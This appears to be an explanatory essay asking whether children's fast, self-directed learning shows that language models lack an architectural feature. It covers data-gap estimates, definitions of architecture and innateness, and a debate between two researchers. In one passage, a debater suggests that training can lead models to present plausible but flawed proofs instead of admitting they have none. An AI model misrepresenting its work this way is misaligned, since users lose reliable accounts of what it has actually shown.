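# Does children's fast, self-directed learning show that language models lack an architectural feature?

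## What differs between a child learning and a language model being trained?

Large language models, the text-producing programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn language from far more words than children do. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) puts this data gap at three to five orders of magnitude, meaning that a model takes in between a thousand and a hundred thousand times as many words as a person. Children also direct much of their own learning. For much of the day, a two-year-old decides what to look at, what to try and when to give up, rather than being given a fixed sequence of examples as a model is.

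Some researchers infer that human brains have a built-in architectural feature that current networks lack. A learning system's architecture is its fixed plan, which covers its parts, how they connect and how information flows through them, as distinct from what the system has learned. Other researchers attribute the difference to knowledge present at birth, earlier learning, better input, self-directed exploration or size alone. People on both sides use "architecture" and "innate" in more than one sense, and they often treat learning from little data and learning on one's own initiative as a single ability.

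### How engineers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units, loosely inspired by nerve cells and joined by connections of varying strength. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight (or parameter), and the weights store what the network has learned. Most leading models share a design called the transformer. Its "attention" mechanism lets the network draw most heavily on the other words that are relevant to the one it is processing.

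The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes the stages of developing a language model. Before training, people collect text from across the internet, clean it, and filter out duplicates and harmful material. The network then goes through pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word).

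In a simplified step of pretraining, the network receives "The dog chased the" and assigns a probability to every token that could follow. Suppose it gives "cat" a probability of 0.20, and the text does continue with "cat". The penalty is the negative logarithm of 0.20, about 1.61. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the penalty, and the training program then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. If "cat" receives 0.25 the next time, the penalty falls to about 1.39. The program repeats this over trillions of tokens, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Nobody tells the network that "cat" is a noun. It learns whatever grammar and facts it does because they help it predict the next token.

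Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text competently but makes a poor assistant. Engineers therefore fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset, such as examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, which scores the model's outputs and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The scores may come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of whether the answer is right.

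After training, the company releases the model, and its weights usually stay fixed from then on. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* stresses how easily outsiders overlook the fact that conversations with users do not change the model. Updates happen in separate phases, when the developer gathers feedback, fine-tunes a new version, tests it and replaces the old one with it.

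A model with fixed weights can still use what a user types. If someone explains the rules of an invented game, the model can often play it for the rest of the conversation. This is in-context learning, which uses examples or instructions in the current input without changing the weights. Continual learning is more demanding because it must make lasting changes to the system during use without erasing what it has already learned. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares methods that change the weights with methods that leave them alone and rely on outside software.

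A language model's weights are usually fixed after training, but there are exceptions. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, describes a popular workaround in which developers freeze the base model and train a small set of extra weights on top of it. *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports a more unusual case from November 2026, in which researchers at six US universities let a model with 27 billion weights edit some of them itself. The best edit raised its score on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate.

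### A toddler with a new toy

*Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) contrasts this process with how a toddler behaves with an unfamiliar toy. Suppose the toy is a box with a lever that opens the lid. The toddler shakes the box, bites it and pulls at whatever sticks out. Another child comes over and presses the lever, the lid springs up, and the toddler tries to copy either the exact gesture or just the result. A parent says "push it gently", and the toddler does. The toddler then pauses, and may be picturing other things to do with the box.

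Dupoux and colleagues count four ways of learning in such an episode: through action, observation, communication and imagination. Two of them have rough counterparts in language model training. Next-token prediction is a form of learning from observation, because the network learns from text that people wrote. Reinforcement learning is a form of learning from action, because the model produces something and receives feedback on it. But the toddler moves between watching and acting within minutes, and keeps learning while using what it has learned. A language model goes through one huge phase of prediction and then a separate phase of reinforcement learning, and engineers choose the data, the rewards, the order and the stopping point. Dupoux and colleagues describe learning in current AI as "outsourced" to human experts.

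The contrast is easy to exaggerate. The toddler controls only part of the lesson, because adults bought the box, invited the other child and gave the instruction. A language model working as an agent, with tools such as a web browser, chooses which page to open next, although those choices don't ordinarily change its weights.

### Speed and autonomy

Speed and autonomy are two traits of toddlers' learning that the debate tends to conflate. Speed here means sample efficiency, which is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill, regardless of how long it takes. A child who takes three years to learn to talk counts as fast if they heard few words in that time. In autonomous learning, the learner chooses what to attend to, what to try and when to switch between watching and acting.

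A learner can be fast without being autonomous. A pupil tied to a fixed syllabus may still need only one example of each rule. Among artificial systems, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, trained a vision network on 132 hours of first-person video from a single child. The network had no say in what it saw. Software drew pairs of frames from the recordings and hid most of the second frame, and the network had to fill in the rest. On most tests of motion, depth and object perception it did about as well as the same network trained on 868 hours from 34 children. (There was some choosing in the background, since the child had decided where to go and what to look at, and the video preserved those decisions.)

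Many programs direct their own learning but learn slowly. A reinforcement-learning program that teaches itself a video game generates its own data by playing, and some such programs also receive an internal reward for reaching situations they find hard to predict. But Dupoux and colleagues, who want AI to learn more by acting, call reinforcement learning notoriously sample-inefficient, meaning that even simple tasks can take a very large number of attempts.

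An argument based on children's speed requires a feature that reduces the data they need, while one based on their autonomy requires a feature that selects their lessons. A learner could select its own lessons and still be slow. The two arguments point to the same feature only if children learn fast because they choose their own lessons, and experiments are needed to test that.

### Seven places where the difference could lie

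A child and a language model differ in many ways, and a table is the easiest way to keep the differences separate. The last column uses a distinction, explained later, between a narrow and a broad sense of "architectural".

| Where | In a language model | In a child | Architectural? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Transformer layers with attention | Brain regions, with pathways that carry each sense to its own area | Yes, in both senses |
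| Learning rule | Backpropagation | Changes at individual synapses, the junctions between nerve cells | Broad sense only |
| Starting weights | Random numbers | Connections that genes and growth have partly shaped before birth | No |
| Objective or reward | Predict the next token, then earn high scores | Perhaps many goals, curiosity among them | Broad sense, if inborn |
| Input | Mostly text | Sights, sounds, touch, conversation | No |
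| Size and computation | Number of weights; calculations per token | Number of synapses; replay of the day's events in sleep | No, if the plan stays the same |
| Control over learning | Engineers choose the lessons | The child chooses many of them | Depends on how the control arises |

*The neuroconnectionist research programme* (2022), a paper on artificial networks as models of the brain, notes that backpropagation is by far the most common learning rule in artificial networks. It contrasts this with Hebbian learning, in which a connection strengthens when the cells at both ends are active together. Hebbian learning is simpler and uses only information available at the connection, and biologists have observed it directly in living tissue.

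Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016), in *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience*, proposed that the brain has many objectives, which vary between regions and change as a child develops. A language model in pretraining has only one, which is to reduce the prediction penalty. The proposal is a hypothesis about brains, but it shows how two learners with the same wiring and experience could learn different things if their objectives differ.

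Frank adds that some of the apparent gap may come from how the two are tested. Psychologists usually give children simple tasks with plenty of support, whereas language models are often tested on long reasoning problems.

### What counts as "architectural"

When engineers speak of "the transformer architecture", they usually mean the model's components and how they are connected. In this narrow sense, only the first row of the table is indisputably architectural.

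The broad sense of "architecture" comes from the study of cognitive architectures, an older field that tries to describe the mind as a whole. *Symbolic Architectures for Cognition* (Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird) defines the architecture as the fixed structure within which the mind processes information. *Progress and Challenges in Research on Cognitive Architectures* (Langley, 2017) compares it to the architecture of a building, which includes the floors, rooms and doors but not the tables, chairs and people. *Thoughts on Architecture* (Rosenbloom, 2023) gives the equation system = architecture + variations, where the variations in a mind are its knowledge and skills. By this standard, a learning rule and a reward that a creature is born with are both architectural, because they stay fixed while knowledge changes.

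Starting weights are present before learning begins, but they are not architecture in either sense because learning changes them. Size is harder to classify. In *Origins of language* (1999), the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman listed the number of layers and units in a network among its architectural properties, along with learning rules. But people who say that language models lack an architectural feature do not mean that the models need more of what they already have, so a larger network with the same design is better treated as a difference of scale.

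Control over learning could be architectural or learned. Dupoux and colleagues propose a built-in control system, a separate component with its own connections to the other components, which would be architectural even in the narrow sense. But a child who learns at school how to revise for a test also gains control over learning, without any change in architecture.

Rosenbloom also points out that architectures come in layers. A program is a variation for the computer that runs it, but it can serve as the architecture for the data it handles if it stays fixed for long enough. The same holds for a language model. Its weights vary during training, but during a single conversation they are part of the fixed structure and only the text changes. Whether something counts as "fixed" therefore depends on the time span, and the sensible span for a comparison with children is the whole period of learning.

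Whether a given system counts as evidence for a missing feature can depend on how broadly "architecture" is defined. Aw and colleagues built their video network on a vision transformer, a standard design for processing images, and mainly changed the prediction task and the way they queried the network afterwards. Someone could call the new task an architectural advance, but only by using the word broadly, because in the narrow sense the architecture was an old one.

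### Two meanings of "innate"

The word "innate" causes similar confusion. Aw and colleagues note that it can refer to learning machinery, such as objectives and architectures, or to content, such as ready-made concepts. Either kind gives a learner an inductive bias, a tendency to favour some generalisations over others before it has seen data that decide between them. One infant might be born with a visual system that is good at finding whatever moves together, and then discover objects within weeks. Another might be born already expecting objects to be solid and to persist when out of sight. At six months, the two infants might behave in much the same way.

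Elman drew the distinction for both brains and artificial networks. In his scheme, content is inborn if genes set the detailed pattern of connections in advance. The equivalent in a network is setting the weights by hand before training. He thought the linguist and psychologist Steven Pinker held this kind of view about language, because Pinker had written in 1994 that what matters is "a certain wiring of the microcircuitry". Elman himself thought it very unlikely that language rests on preset content, and looked for an explanation in machinery and timing.

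Children's learning may also depend on the timing of their development, which is neither an architectural feature nor inborn knowledge. Elman, Bates and colleagues (1996) argued in *Rethinking Innateness* that small shifts in the schedule of development can produce dramatic differences between individuals or species. Babies begin life short-sighted and with limited control of their muscles, and Dupoux and colleagues mention the idea that these limits act as a curriculum by keeping early lessons simple. An engineer can imitate this curriculum by showing a network easy material first, and can imitate inborn knowledge by loading suitable weights before training starts, without changing the network's architecture in either case.

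## How does the argument from children to a missing feature run?

People who argue that language models lack an architectural feature infer this from how differently children and models learn. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen makes this argument in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), a written debate with Abram Demski about how soon a machine will match human general intelligence. Demski put the chance of this happening by 2030 at roughly 60%, which Benson-Tilsen thought was far too confident.

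### The argument in steps

Benson-Tilsen's case depends on a special sense of the word "originarily". A person gains an idea originarily by being its origin, for instance by working it out alone, and non-originarily by copying it. An originary idea can be old, since people sometimes reinvent what others already know. But every new idea is originary, because there was nobody to copy it from.

His example is the chair. He thinks that a small child learns to think of chairs largely independently, and only later connects the thought with the word "chair". A language model meets the word in sentences by people who already have the concept. With this distinction in place, the argument runs roughly as follows:

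1. Children do most of their learning originarily.
2. Language models do not. They take most of their concepts from what people have written.
3. Models do poorly on truly novel tasks and need far more data than people do. A person who knew everything a model knows could also do much more with it.
4. A strong mind needs many algorithmic ideas, meaning principles for how to learn and think. Evolution found them through an enormous search, and engineers have found only a few.
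5. The best explanation of the differences between children and models is that models lack some of these ideas.

Conclusion: current AI systems lack several algorithmic ideas that human brains use, and more training of the present kind will not supply them.

The evidence for the claim about children is informal. Benson-Tilsen says he draws on his own experience of thinking hard, conversations with people working through difficult problems, and time spent with children in situations new to them.

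He also has a reason to expect brains to contain design ideas that engineers have missed. Evolution selects for success over a whole lifetime, so it can favor a small genetic change to learning that helps only after 20 years, just as it can favor one that helps within half a second. AI developers get most of their feedback from short tasks and small training runs, so they are likely to miss features whose benefits take a long time to appear. Demski agreed with this and with the prediction that AI systems would have lopsided abilities as a result.

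Benson-Tilsen mostly leaves the fifth step implicit. He often argues only that nobody has strong evidence that engineers already have the necessary ideas. He says a learning program is as unlikely to contain the algorithms of general intelligence by chance as scraps of steel are to form a bridge by chance. Demski replied that bridges become much more likely once people are trying to build them. Benson-Tilsen's weaker claim is easier to defend, but it gives a reason for doubt about current systems without establishing that they lack anything.

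"Algorithmic ideas" also covers more than wiring. Benson-Tilsen uses "Architecture", with a capital letter, to mean the code, the whole training setup and the trained model together. This is wider than even the broad sense of the word, because it includes learned weights. He allows that every component of a future general intelligence might use deep learning, the family of methods behind today's networks. If engineers closed the gap with a new training objective and left the transformer unchanged, he could fairly say he had been right, but someone who had predicted a missing circuit could not.

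### Demski's objections

Demski accepted much of the description of current models. He found that a model could explain category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics, as well as an interactive textbook could, but made basic mistakes when he asked for something slightly different from the textbook's examples. Its attempts to prove new theorems usually looked plausible but contained a hidden error, often circular reasoning. But he suspected that the training was at fault. Developers reward models for doing what users ask, which can favour giving a bad proof over admitting to having none.

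He had once believed in a deeper limit, that transformers could not represent human concepts properly and so had to memorise many separate cases where a person needs one generalisation. He changed his mind because of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on about as many words as a child encounters. By his account, transformers with some architectural changes and repeated passes through the text reached the level of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. His earlier view had implied that this was impossible.

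Benson-Tilsen replied by asking whether the models therefore do much worse. GPT-2 was far weaker than the models the two were arguing about. Demski said that the competitors had small budgets, and that a larger effort might reach the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, on the same amount of text. The BabyLM result is evidence against the claim that transformers cannot learn much from so little text, but it doesn't show that they can learn as much as a child does. The prediction about GPT-4 needs separate evidence. The competitors' architectural changes also complicate Demski's argument, because someone who believes a feature is missing could say that these changes had started to supply it.

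Demski also suggested that current models may be too small. Larger models generally learn more from the same data, and he compared a current model to a parrot trained on the whole internet. The parrot might do well on textbook examples but fail to generalise because its brain is small. If current models fail for the same reason, larger networks might overcome the limitation without any new principle.

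Benson-Tilsen replied that a sufficiently large network may well have some setting of its weights that would implement the right algorithms, but that the existence of a solution among all possible circuits is no evidence that training will find it. He also didn't think the training text would lead there. Mathematicians publish finished proofs and leave out nearly all the failed ideas and half-formed combinations that came before, so the papers a model is trained on show very little of how discovery works.

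Demski thought the disagreement probably depended on whether the important algorithms are within the network's reach and whether training favours them. He expected both conditions to hold soon, partly because of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. He argued that a model that kept improving at proving theorems would eventually run out of memorised tactics and have to invent new abstractions while working on a problem.

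Demski's most direct evidence that models can already form ideas was a paper by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, known in the debate as the "connect the dots" paper. It reports that models can state facts that are implied by many separate training examples but appear in none of them. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model on inputs and outputs of an unnamed function, *f*, without showing it the function's code. If the examples included *f*(2) = 7, *f*(5) = 13 and *f*(10) = 23, for instance, the rule would be to double the number and add three. When asked afterwards what *f* was, a model could sometimes write correct code for it. Demski took this as a sign that models are slightly creative, and expected the ability to grow.

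Benson-Tilsen thought the result was beside the point, because the model already had the mental elements and learned only which of them the label "*f*" referred to. In the example above, a model that has read a lot of code already knows how to double and add. The child's achievement with chairs is supposed to come earlier, when the child forms the concept that the label will name.

Demski complained that this was like "god-of-the-gaps" reasoning, in which people treat whatever science has not yet explained as the work of God. Someone who keeps redefining creativity can always exclude what machines have done so far. Benson-Tilsen thought Demski had misread the paper. Benson-Tilsen's reading of the experiment is reasonable, but it raises a problem for his own example. A child presumably builds the concept of a chair out of familiar things such as solid surfaces, legs and the act of sitting.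 If new combinations of old elements never count as originary, the child's chair may not count either. If some combinations do count, he needs a way to tell which ones.

### Equal experience

Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, reaches a similar conclusion by considering driving. A teenager can learn to drive in about 30 hours, while companies train self-driving systems on billions of miles of data. Byrnes accepts that the comparison is unfair, because the teenager already has years of other experience. He therefore imagines giving any general learning algorithm known today the equivalent of 18 years to explore virtual worlds, watch videos and read books, followed by 30 hours in real cars with minimal instruction. He says that none would then drive as well as a person.

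Nobody has run this experiment, and Byrnes's evidence for the outcome is indirect. He argues that if such an algorithm existed, somebody would have used it already, because it would be far easier than what companies such as Waymo and Tesla have done. He considers and rejects two other reasons companies might have held back: that the computation would cost too much, and that the finished system would not fit in a car.

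He was responding to an essay on the forum LessWrong whose author attributes most of deep learning's apparent inefficiency to causes other than a missing principle. The author guessed there was a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged EfficientZero V2, a program that learns a model of its environment and plans with it, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. The author estimated that this system would need more than a thousand times the memory of Tesla's current in-car computer. But the author agreed that a few algorithmic ideas are missing, especially for training a good world model, which predicts what will happen next and what the learner's own actions will change. The two disagree mainly about how unfamiliar those ideas will be and how much computation they will need.

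Byrnes holds experience equal, so if his prediction is right, neither earlier learning nor richer input can explain the whole difference. He gives another reason to doubt that the volume of input matters much. He roughly estimates that more than 99% of the sensory data reaching the brain is visual, yet people blind from birth are about as capable as sighted people except at tasks that directly require sight.

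Even with equal experience, a brain and a language model would differ in their starting connections and size. Byrnes grants that it is coherent to suppose the brain resembles a language model with 100 trillion weights and learns efficiently because of its size. He rejects this explanation because brains and such models differ in many other ways. For example, brains keep learning throughout life, and the small circuits of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, look nothing like transformer layers. These differences are good reasons to doubt that a brain is just a very large transformer, but to explain why children need less data, he would also have to show that one of them reduces the data needed.

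### What the inference has to rule out

The step from the observed differences to a missing feature is an inference to the best explanation. A doctor reasons this way when diagnosing measles from a fever and a rash. The diagnosis is only as good as the doctor's reasons for thinking measles explains the symptoms better than other diseases that cause them.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, shows how much depends on the rivals. Let *F* be the hypothesis that brains have a special architectural feature, *R* the hypothesis that children need less data because they start with useful knowledge, and *E* the data gap. Then:

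odds of *F* against *R* after seeing *E* = odds before × P(*E* given *F*) / P(*E* given *R*)

Suppose, for illustration, that a large data gap is 90% likely if *F* is true and 80% likely if *R* is true. The last fraction is then 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely, with no other explanation in play, should now give *F* a probability of about 53%. Inborn knowledge, earlier learning, better input and greater size would each make a gap likely, so observing one is only weak evidence for any of them over the others. Experiments in which the explanations predict different outcomes provide more useful evidence. For instance, if earlier learning is the cause, giving a network similar earlier learning should shrink the gap without any change to its architecture.

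When two learners receive the same lessons and one learns much faster, the learners or their circumstances must differ in some way, but the difference need not be in their architecture. For example, two copies of one transformer have the same architecture, but one may have random weights while the other has already been trained on a large library of English. If both are then given a few hundred film reviews marked as favourable or unfavourable, the trained copy will normally learn to sort new reviews much sooner.

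The way people acquire a skill also doesn't establish what the skill requires. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess to a superhuman standard, trained on about 40 million games against itself, according to Byrnes. A person playing twelve hours a day, at an hour a game, would need more than 9,000 years to play that many. Grandmasters evidently have some way of learning from far fewer games, but AlphaZero surpassed them without it. The argument that machines need the human method is therefore stronger for learning from little data than for playing chess well. Benson-Tilsen's argument is open to the same objection where it moves from how models acquire concepts to the kinds of thinking they cannot do.

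### New mathematics from a model trained on human text

In 2025, Benson-Tilsen and Demski agreed that language models did poorly on truly novel tasks. By the end of 2026 this was no longer true in mathematics, where Claude, Anthropic's language model, had solved one famous open problem and helped solve another.

The invariant subspace problem concerns Hilbert spaces, which extend ordinary geometry to infinitely many dimensions. An operator *T* is a rule that moves the points of such a space while respecting addition and scaling. A subspace *M* is invariant if *T* sends every point of *M* to a point in *M*. The zero point alone and the whole space are always invariant, so mathematicians look for a subspace in between. In finite-dimensional complex spaces with at least two dimensions, every operator has one. For decades nobody knew whether every bounded operator (one that cannot stretch points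 by an unlimited factor) on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space has one that is closed, meaning it contains all its limit points.

On 2 December 2026, Anthropic released a five-page paper by Claude showing that the answer to the invariant subspace problem is no. According to the Vietnamese news site CafeF, in *AI tuyên bố giải được bài toán bế tắc hàng chục năm* (2026), the paper builds an operator as the limit of a sequence of operators on larger and larger finite-dimensional spaces, joining copies together with very small disturbances. It then assumes that the finished operator has an invariant subspace of the required kind and derives a contradiction. Go Check Yourself, in *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), rebuilt the machine-readable proof and ran it through three proof checkers. The auditors also confirmed that the formal statement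 is about Hilbert spaces rather than the more general Banach spaces, for which mathematicians had found counterexamples decades earlier.

CafeF reports that Claude's idea for the proof began with an OpenAI preprint of 27 September that settled a weaker problem. Claude read it on 5 November, and the proof was ready by 14 November. Human mathematicians often work this way, reading someone else's argument and extending it. Claude could have copied part of the approach, but it had no solution to copy. On Benson-Tilsen's own definition, whatever was new in the construction was originary.

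The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is harder to interpret because a human mathematician did more of the work. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, states that all the non-trivial zeros of a certain function have real part one-half. It implies that prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they could be. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who worked with Claude, released a proof on 20 November 2026. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that the proof was correct and established the standard statement of the hypothesis.

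Alpöge began with Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting, according to the Hindustan Times article *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Stepanov's proof uses a technique from calculus that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge found a substitute, a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. The Associated Press article *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* quotes him as writing that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (IBTimes Australia, 2026) reports that Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and that some of Claude's later advances went beyond his command of the mathematics, so he is unlikely to have supplied those parts himself. But the strategy was partly his, so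 the invariant subspace result is clearer evidence that a model can originate an idea.

Together the two results undermine the step from "models do not learn as children do" to "models cannot originate ideas". Claude learned mathematics largely from human writing, followed by further training, and still produced mathematics that nobody had written. Benson-Tilsen could reply that engineers discovered some of the missing algorithmic ideas after 2025. He could then keep his view of what a mind needs, but he would have to give up the claim that current systems lack those ideas.

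In the debate he predicted, more specifically, that language models probably would not come up on their own with many mathematical concepts as interesting as those of human mathematicians within the next few years. Two proofs are not many concepts, and people still helped with the work. An unreleased version of Claude improved a bound on the zeros of Riemann's function in August 2026, but Anthropic reported that the model was sceptical of its finding at first and reached the result after "some encouraging prompts".

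Benson-Tilsen also predicted that models would not match the performance of 2025's systems with 300 times less training data, though he later thought the figure should have been 1,000 or 3,000. The mathematical results are not evidence for or against that prediction, because a model may originate an idea and still have been trained very differently from a child, on far more text than any person could read.

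## How much less data does a child use?

By the age of three, a typical child has heard about 20 million words. Developers train leading language models on tens of trillions. Estimates of the ratio run from about a thousand to more than a million, because people compare children of different ages with different models.

### Recording a child's day

Many counts of the words children hear start with a recorder that a child wears at home. *From data to discovery*, a review of speech technology in research on children, describes the most common system, LENA (Language Environment Analysis). Its recorder has a single microphone and fits in a chest pocket sewn into the child's clothes. Software sorts the sound into women's speech, men's speech, the wearer's own voice, other children, television, noise and silence, and estimates how many words the adults spoke.

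The software's accuracy varies. *Home language environment in relation to language outcome in Brazilian toddlers* cites checks against human coders in which agreement on adult words was 98.5% for Korean but only 75% for Swedish. Researchers who want firmer numbers transcribe part of the recording by hand. In *Comparing language input in homes of young blind and sighted children*, Campbell, Righter and colleagues (2025) used a program to pick 15 two-minute stretches at random from each recording, which averaged about 15 hours. About 27% of those stretches contained no speech. A count based only on talkative stretches would therefore be much too high.

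Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, used hand transcripts of 42 children from two earlier studies. Adults spoke to these children at an average of 1,537 words an hour. Frank assumed 12 waking hours a day and 30.4 days a month:

1,537 × 12 × 30.4 ≈ 561,000 words a month

That makes about 20 million words by the third birthday, if adults talk to a baby as much as they talk to a toddler. Frank checked this assumption in four other sets of home recordings and found no significant change in the hourly rate between 8 and 36 months. He estimates that children in general hear 100,000 to 1 million words a month, or at most roughly 30 to 40 million by age three.

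These figures count running words, so a child who hears "no" forty times has heard forty words. Some counts include talk the child overhears, while others cover only child-directed speech, meaning speech addressed to the child. In an interview for Stanford Engineering's *The future of language learning*, Frank explained that the figure of a million words a month includes everything people say around a child. That would include parents discussing a credit card bill, from which a baby probably learns little.

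The number of words children hear varies widely between families. In Frank's data, a child one standard deviation above the median hears 1.71 times as many words as the median child, who hears 1.71 times as many as a child one standard deviation below. About two-thirds of children should fall between those limits, which are roughly 330,000 and 960,000 words a month, or 12 million and 35 million by age three. This difference between households is large, but far smaller than the gap between any household and a language model. Children at the low end still learn to talk, so the typical child hears more words than a child needs.

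### Working out the ratio

Older people have heard more words, and most of them also read. Frank (2023) estimated that a 20-year-old from a talkative environment has heard about 200 million words, and that someone who also read two or three books a week for 10 to 15 years could reach 400 million. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) uses a figure of 350 million by college age. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) estimates about 200 million by adulthood, based on 2,000 words heard or read an hour.

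Figures for models are less certain, because many companies keep the size of their training data secret. *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) gives a range of 1 trillion to 10 trillion words for modern models, compared with 10 million to 100 million for a child in early development. Patel puts the training data of the leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens.

Suppose a model trains on 30 trillion tokens. English text has about 1.3 tokens per word, so the comparison with Frank's typical three-year-old is:

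30 trillion tokens ÷ 1.3 ≈ 23 trillion words

23 trillion ÷ 20.2 million ≈ 1.1 million

The same calculation gives very different results for other people and for older models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2020, which trained on about 500 billion tokens.

| Person | Words so far | Ratio for GPT-3 | Ratio for a model trained on 30 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-year-old who hears little speech | 3.6 million | 107,000 | 6.4 million |
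| Typical three-year-old | 20 million | 19,000 | 1.1 million |
| Twelve-year-old | 100 million | 3,800 | 230,000 |
| Twenty-year-old who reads a lot | 400 million | 960 | 58,000 |

The figure for twelve-year-olds comes from *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025), which equates the larger training set of the BabyLM Challenge with a child's input up to that age.

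The largest ratios in the table are the least fair, because they compare a toddler's words with the training data of a model that can write software and discuss tax law. Comparing the newer model with the 20-year-old is fairer and lowers the ratio to tens of thousands. Even this probably overstates the gap for any single skill, since part of the model's training text covered subjects and languages that the 20-year-old never learned.

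A fairer method is to choose one skill and compare how much language each learner had received when it acquired that skill. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) does this for grammar with Pythia, a family of small language models. The test, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. A Pythia model with 160 million weights scored 74% after about 230 billion words, and one with 410 million weights scored 81%. A child has heard roughly 100 million words by age 13, plausibly between 50 and 200 million. Pythia's 230 billion words are therefore about 2,300 times the child's total, or between 1,150 and 4,600 times across that range.

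But 230 billion words is just the length of Pythia's training run, and a model might learn much of the grammar from far less. Feng and colleagues trained a small model on transcripts from 20 families, about 2.8 million tokens. It scored 67% on a simpler grammar test, where guessing would again give 50%, but did no better than chance on a test of everyday knowledge about physical and social situations. A network can thus learn some grammar from less speech than a toddler hears, while learning almost nothing measurable about how the world works. So no single ratio can describe how much less data a child uses to learn both.

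### Do the senses make up the difference?

Counting only words leaves out most of what a child takes in. A toddler who hears "ball" may also be squeezing the ball or watching it roll. If this sensory input counts as data, the child may have received more than a language model.

Measuring data in bits allows a rough comparison. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Zheng and Meister estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) that the human senses gather about a billion bits a second, mostly through the eyes. One eye has 6 million cones, the cells that detect colour and fine detail. Each cone can transmit about 270 bits a second, for a total of about 1.6 billion.

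English text carries far less information than its length suggests, because readers can often guess the next letter. Zheng and Meister use a figure of one bit per character, or about five bits per word. At that rate, 23 trillion words contain about 115 trillion bits. A child awake for 12 hours a day would receive that much through the senses in under three days. By age three, the child would have received about 400 times as much information as the model's text contains.

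The usual reply is that most of the sensory signal is redundant. Thousands of neighbouring cells respond almost identically to a white wall, and the wall looks the same now as it did a second ago. The eye removes much of this repetition. Zheng and Meister calculate that the optic nerve, which carries signals from the eye to the brain, can transmit at most 100 million bits a second. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an estimate of about 10 million for the retina's output. *The restless brain*, a paper on the brain's spontaneous activity, puts that output at 1 million, and says that 10,000 bits a second reach the layer where signals enter the visual cortex.

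| Stage of vision | Bits per second | Total by age three, compared with 23 trillion words of text |
|---|---|---|
| Cones (Zheng and Meister, rounded) | 1 billion | 400 times as much |
| Optic nerve, upper limit (Zheng and Meister) | 100 million | 40 times as much |
| Output of the retina (*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*) | 10 million | 4 times as much |
| Output of the retina (*The restless brain*) | 1 million | less than half as much |
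| Entry to the visual cortex (*The restless brain*) | 10,000 | about 1/240 as much |

Whether a three-year-old has received more data than a language model therefore depends on where along the visual pathway one measures it and on which estimate one accepts. Estimates of the retina's output differ by a factor of up to a hundred.

Zheng and Meister argue that even the lower figures exaggerate what the brain learns. In typing, speech and memory contests, people handle only about 10 bits a second. For example, a typist who produces two words a second, at five characters per word and one bit per character, produces 10 bits a second. Someone who absorbed information at that rate for a hundred years without sleeping would take in less than 4 gigabytes. Zheng and Meister answer the objection that the brain also learns unconsciously by citing an experiment in which researchers raised kittens among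 vertical stripes. The kittens saw edge orientations spanning about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180. A brain that learned this perfectly would have gained log₂(180/40), or about two bits.

The kitten calculation is correct for the angles of edges, but a scene contains much more to learn. The video network of Aw and colleagues, for instance, learned regularities of motion and depth, which are much richer than a spread of angles. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* also notes that researchers dispute the figure of 10 bits a second. That figure measures how fast people can act on information or report it, which is not obviously a limit on how fast experience can change the brain. Zheng and Meister accept that unconscious learning might bypass the limit, but they know of no convincing explanation of how it could.

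Patel instead measures sensory input in tokens. He guesses that a person receives tens to hundreds of billions of them from birth to adulthood, but doesn't show how he got that figure. A young adult has been awake for roughly 380 million seconds, so 100 billion tokens would mean about 260 a second for all the senses together. That total would be 300 times less than the data for a model trained on 30 trillion tokens. Dividing each glance into more tokens could make the gap disappear. Because the answer depends on an arbitrary choice of unit, people who grow up without one of the senses provide a better test.

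### Blind children's first words

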